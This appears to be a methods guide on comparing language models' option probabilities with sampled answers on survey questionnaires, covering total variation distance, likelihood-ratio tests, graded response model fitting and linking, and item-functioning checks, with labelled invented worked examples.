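The researcher asks for a short JSON reply containing one digit and reads the option probabilities at the digit's position. The researcher then uses the same prompt to sample about 30 answers at temperature 1, without excluding unlikely tokens. It is worth running the questionnaire in both the original and the reversed option order, comparing the probabilities with the sampled answers within each order, and then averaging across the two orders.

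Each sampled answer should be compared with probabilities from the same prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, varied the wording and option order between calls to spread out the answers of simulated survey participants. If a study did this for its sampled answers but read the probabilities from a single prompt, the effect of those variations would look like a disagreement between the probabilities and the sampled answers.

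The probability outside the options should have its own column, as should refusals and unreadable replies. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) compared human answers with option probabilities that had not been rescaled. Its baseline model gave the options almost no probability, so the measured distance stayed near .5 regardless of the human answers. Rescaling avoids this, and the extra column shows how much probability lay outside the options before rescaling. Fei and colleagues wrote their prompt to concentrate probability on the option letters, and only 0.56 per cent fell elsewhere across their 189 models, so the leftover can be small.

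### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions p and q is

TVD = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

It is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and it ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The counts below are invented.

| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's probabilities | .02 | .08 | .20 | .60 | .10 |
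| Invented counts from 30 answers | 0 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Share of answers | 0 | .133 | .267 | .467 | .133 |
| Absolute difference | .020 | .053 | .067 | .133 | .033 |

The differences add up to .307, so the distance is .153. The mean answer is 3.60, close to the expected score of 3.68.

A distance of .153 looks large, but even answers drawn from exactly these probabilities would rarely match them. Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution*, use a formula for the average gap between a count Y and its expected value np over n draws:

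E|Y − np| = 2m C(n, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁺¹

Here m is np rounded down, plus 1, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m draws from n. Adding the result over the five options and dividing by 2n gives the expected distance. (Berend and Kontorovich leave out the ½ in their definition, so their distances are twice as large.)

| Answers drawn from Model A | Expected distance from sampling alone |
|---|---|
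| 10 | .19 |
| 30 | .12 |
| 100 | .06 |
| 1,000 | .02 |

With 30 answers, the distance has a standard deviation of about .05, by a normal approximation. Roughly one sample in five would be at least as far from the probabilities as the invented sample, so its distance is not evidence of a mismatch.

No single cut-off works for every cell. For Model B, which puts .90 on one option, the expected distance with 30 answers is only .06, and many real cells are even more concentrated. When Jang and colleagues put opinion questions to GPT-4o 50 times at temperature 1, it gave the same answer every time for 57 per cent of the combinations of persona and question, although fifty identical answers are still compatible with a probability of about .94 for that option. The simplest solution is a simulation in which the researcher draws 30 answers from each recorded vector, computes the distance, repeats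 this a few thousand times, and sees where the observed distance falls among the simulated ones.

Averaging over cells makes the test much more sensitive. With 20 models and 24 items, all as variable as Model A, the average distance would have a standard error of about .002. However, the excess over the expected value understates the true distance. If the written answers moved .05 of the probability from option 4 to option 3, the average distance would rise only from .116 to about .130. A researcher can better estimate the size of a shift by averaging the signed differences for each option across models.

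Two further measures fill gaps in the total variation distance. Suppose the 30 answers were ten 3s and twenty 4s. The mean would be 3.67 and the distance .20, only just unusual. Yet Model A gives options 1, 2 and 5 a combined probability of .20, so a sample without any of them should occur about once in 800 tries. A likelihood-ratio statistic is more sensitive to missing options:

G = 2 Σ_k n_k log(n_k / (n q_k))

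An option with a count of zero adds nothing to the sum. G is 14.4 here, while it would average about 4 for samples from Model A.

The total variation distance also ignores the order of the options, as *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) points out in a study of simulated opinion surveys. Moving .15 of the probability from option 4 to option 5 counts the same as moving it to option 1. The Wasserstein distance, which sums the absolute differences between the cumulative probabilities, gives .15 for the first move and .45 for the second. The second move would also change a trait estimate far more.

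### Fitting both inputs and putting them on one scale

The two fits should differ only in the data. A researcher can use the weighted criterion for both, with each model's probability vector in one fit and the proportion of its 30 answers in each category in the other. Fitting the answers with standard software and the vectors with a different method would mix the effect of the data with the effect of the estimator.

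Each fit has its own origin and unit, so the raw parameters are not comparable. To bring the sampled fit onto the scale of the probability fit, choose two numbers A and B and apply

θ* = Aθ + B, b* = Ab + B, a* = a/A

For example, the probability fit might give an item a discrimination of 1.5 and thresholds of −2, −1, 0 and 1.5, while the sampled fit gives 1.8 and −1.75, −0.92, −0.08 and 1.17. Rescaling with A = 1.2 and B = 0.1 turns the second set into the first, so the two fits differ only in scale.

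A and B should be estimated from all the items together. The easiest way is to match the mean and standard deviation of the thresholds, but one badly estimated outer threshold can distort the result. It is safer to choose the A and B that bring the items' expected-score curves as close together as possible.

This method assumes that the questionnaire as a whole behaves the same way under both inputs. A researcher could instead match the means and standard deviations of the traits, which assumes that the models as a group behave the same way. A shift or stretch common to all items appears in the traits under the first assumption and in the item parameters under the second. The data cannot determine which description is right, so the values of A and B belong in the results.

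After linking, the useful comparisons are:

- **Discrimination:** the ratio of the two estimates for each item.
- **Thresholds:** their differences, or, for items with low discrimination, the difference between the fitted response curves, because those thresholds are unstable.
- **Trait order:** the rank correlation, together with the pairs of models that change places.
- **Intervals:** the width of each interval, and an interval for each difference.

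The interval for a difference between the two fits' estimates depends on their correlation as well as their standard errors, because both fits use the same models. If each discrimination has a standard error of 0.20 and the two estimates correlate at .9, the difference has a standard error of 0.09. Treating the fits as independent would give 0.28. A bootstrap accounts for the correlation by resampling whole models (or whole model families), keeping each model's two records together, and repeating both fits and the linking each time.

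Refitting the items also matters, because holding their parameters fixed leaves out some of the uncertainty in ability. For Takayama and Shimizu's 22 models, the typical standard error of ability from the combined data was 0.175 with the item parameters fixed and 0.239 with their uncertainty included.

The researcher can also use simulation to see how much the parameters would differ by chance. They draw 30 answers from every recorded probability vector, fit the GRM to those answers, link it to the probability fit and record the differences, then repeat this many times. If the observed differences in discrimination, thresholds and trait order fall within the simulated range, sampling error is enough to explain them.

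### Does an item behave differently by input?

Even when the two inputs agree overall, they may disagree on a single item. Differential item functioning means that respondents with the same trait level answer an item differently depending on another factor. That factor is usually the group they belong to, but here it is the input.

Most tests for it compare separate groups of people, such as men and women. The paired design uses the same models on both sides of the comparison, which automatically holds the trait constant. The simplest test subtracts each model's expected score on an item from its mean sampled answer and averages the differences over models.

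Suppose that, across 20 models, the average difference is 0.30 on one item and 0.05 on a typical item. The first item's difference is therefore 0.25 larger than is typical. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.40 across models, the standard error is 0.40/√20, or 0.09, and the 0.25 excess is 2.8 standard errors from zero.

A test for independent groups would use the standard deviation of the scores themselves, 0.89, which gives a standard error of 0.28, too large to detect the effect. Takayama and Shimizu avoid this problem in their standard errors for items by keeping a model's two records in one cluster.

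If the difference grows with the trait, the discrimination probably depends on the input as well. Regressing each model's difference on its trait estimate tests for this. A full GRM version estimates one θ per model across both inputs, with separate parameters for each input on the tested item and shared parameters on the other items. That adds five parameters per tested item, which is a lot for 20 models. Testing 24 items at the 5 per cent level will flag about one by chance, so the p-values need a correction such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Kreutner and colleagues used in their comparisons.

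If the conditions match, no item should fail, because the software draws each digit from the recorded probabilities. A failure is then probably due to a fault in the data collection, such as a parsing error or a hidden cut-off on unlikely tokens. The test is more informative about the questionnaire when one input comes from free-text replies.

### Where the GRM fits the vectors badly

A probability vector can also show that the GRM is the wrong model for an answer. The next table shows the results of fitting four vectors to the worked item (a = 1.5, thresholds at −2, −1, 0 and 1.5) by maximising the weighted criterion, including the total variation distance between each vector and the GRM's probabilities at the estimated θ. The last two vectors are invented.

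| Vector | Estimated θ | Distance from the GRM at that θ |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: .02, .08, .20, .60, .10 | 0.41 | .11 |
| Model B: 0, .02, .03, .90, .05 | 0.75 | .39 |
| Neutral: 0, .10, .80, .10, 0 | −0.49 | .44 |
| Split: .45, .05, 0, .05, .45 | −0.31 | .76 |

The split model puts 90 per cent of its probability on the two extreme answers, where the fitted GRM predicts 14 per cent. But its trait estimate is close to that of the neutral model, which almost never uses the extremes, so anyone who saw only the trait estimates would think both models were moderate. A single sampled answer of 5 from the split model would look like ordinary strong agreement, but 30 samples would show answers at both extremes.

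Suppose a model puts .60 of the probability on "strongly disagree" and .30 on "strongly agree". It may sometimes read the item in the opposite sense, or it may favour the first and last labels. Because the split is uneven, reversing the order of the options helps to separate these explanations. If the split depends on content, the larger share will stay with "strongly disagree" after the reversal, whereas a preference for labels would shift it to "strongly agree".

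The GRM can hold for a population of models even if it fits single cells poorly, because only the averages have to match the curve. To check this, the researcher can sort the models into a few groups by θ, average the vectors within each group, and compare the averages with the fitted probabilities. If the averages match but the single cells don't, the item parameters may still be usable, but the GRM's probabilities shouldn't be read as any one model's chances of giving each answer.

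The same plot can show agreement falling and then rising along the trait. Lei and Rodriguez discuss two models for such items. The older generalized graded unfolding model has symmetric curves and requires respondents at both ends of the scale to disagree strongly. Their own model drops the symmetry and also allows both ends to agree strongly. Both models describe differences between respondents, so they don't address a split within one language model's probability vector.

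### Do the options behave as ordered?

A GRM assumes that the five options form an ordered scale. Fei and colleagues' nominal model, with its separate slope for every option, can check this. In this model, the log-odds of option k against option k − 1 are

(a_k − a_{k−1})θ + (c_k − c_{k−1})

If the slopes rise from option 1 to option 5, higher options become more likely relative to lower ones as the trait increases, as they should on an ordered scale. If the slopes also rise in equal steps, the nominal model becomes the generalized partial credit model. Estimated slopes of −1.5, −1.4, −0.1, 1.4 and 1.6 would mean that the trait separates disagreement from agreement but hardly separates "agree" from "strongly agree". If the midpoint had a higher slope than "agree", the options would be out of order.

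Fei and colleagues used questions with right answers and between two and ten unordered options. They found that knowing which wrong option a model preferred gave slightly more than twice as much information about its ability as knowing only whether it was right. Ability estimates based only on the wrong answers had a rank correlation of .943 with estimates based on all the data. The doubling would not carry over to a questionnaire, since a GRM already uses the identity of the option. But the findings suggest that separate slopes capture real differences between the options.

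Differences in sharpness and preferences for certain positions can affect the slopes of a plain nominal model, so the slopes need careful interpretation. Fei and colleagues could estimate each model's position preferences because the letter of the correct answer varied. A questionnaire in one fixed order doesn't have this variation, which is another reason to collect both orders.

A researcher can compare the models formally by following their five-fold cross-validation. The researcher hides a fifth of the cells, fits the GRM, the partial credit model and the nominal model to the rest, and scores how well each predicts the hidden vectors. The nominal model has eight free parameters per five-option item and the other two have five, so it should predict better only if its extra slopes describe something stable. Fei and colleagues report useful item parameters from as few as five language models,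 but they judged usefulness by predicting right and wrong answers, which is easier than establishing the order of five slopes.

### What to report and how to decide

Another researcher would need the following to repeat the analysis:

- the exact model versions, hosts and dates, and which models belong to one family;
- the full prompts, with the option labels and orders;
- the position of the reading, the tokens counted as each option, and the probability left outside them;
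- the temperature, any token cut-off, the number of answers, and the rules for parsing, retries and refusals;
- the probability vector and the answer counts for every cell;
- the estimation method, the weight of each vector, the scale constraints, the linking constants and the clusters behind the standard errors.

The per-cell data matter most, because with them others can redo every later step differently.

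It also helps to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, for example 0.1 points in an item's mean score, because a non-significant test may only mean that the study was small. The inputs agree for practical purposes if the whole interval for the difference lies within the chosen limit.

If the two inputs agree and the aim is to describe models under this exact prompt, probabilities are the better input, especially for outer thresholds and short questionnaires. If they disagree and the aim is to describe what users would read, the researcher should use sampled answers in the format users see, however precise the probabilities are. A comparison that includes models with hidden probabilities should use sampled answers for every model unless the paired test shows agreement on each item. When only the ranking matters and both inputs produce the same one, the researcher can use the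 cheaper input. If many vectors are split or the option slopes are out of order, changing the input won't help, because the items need a different response model or different wording.
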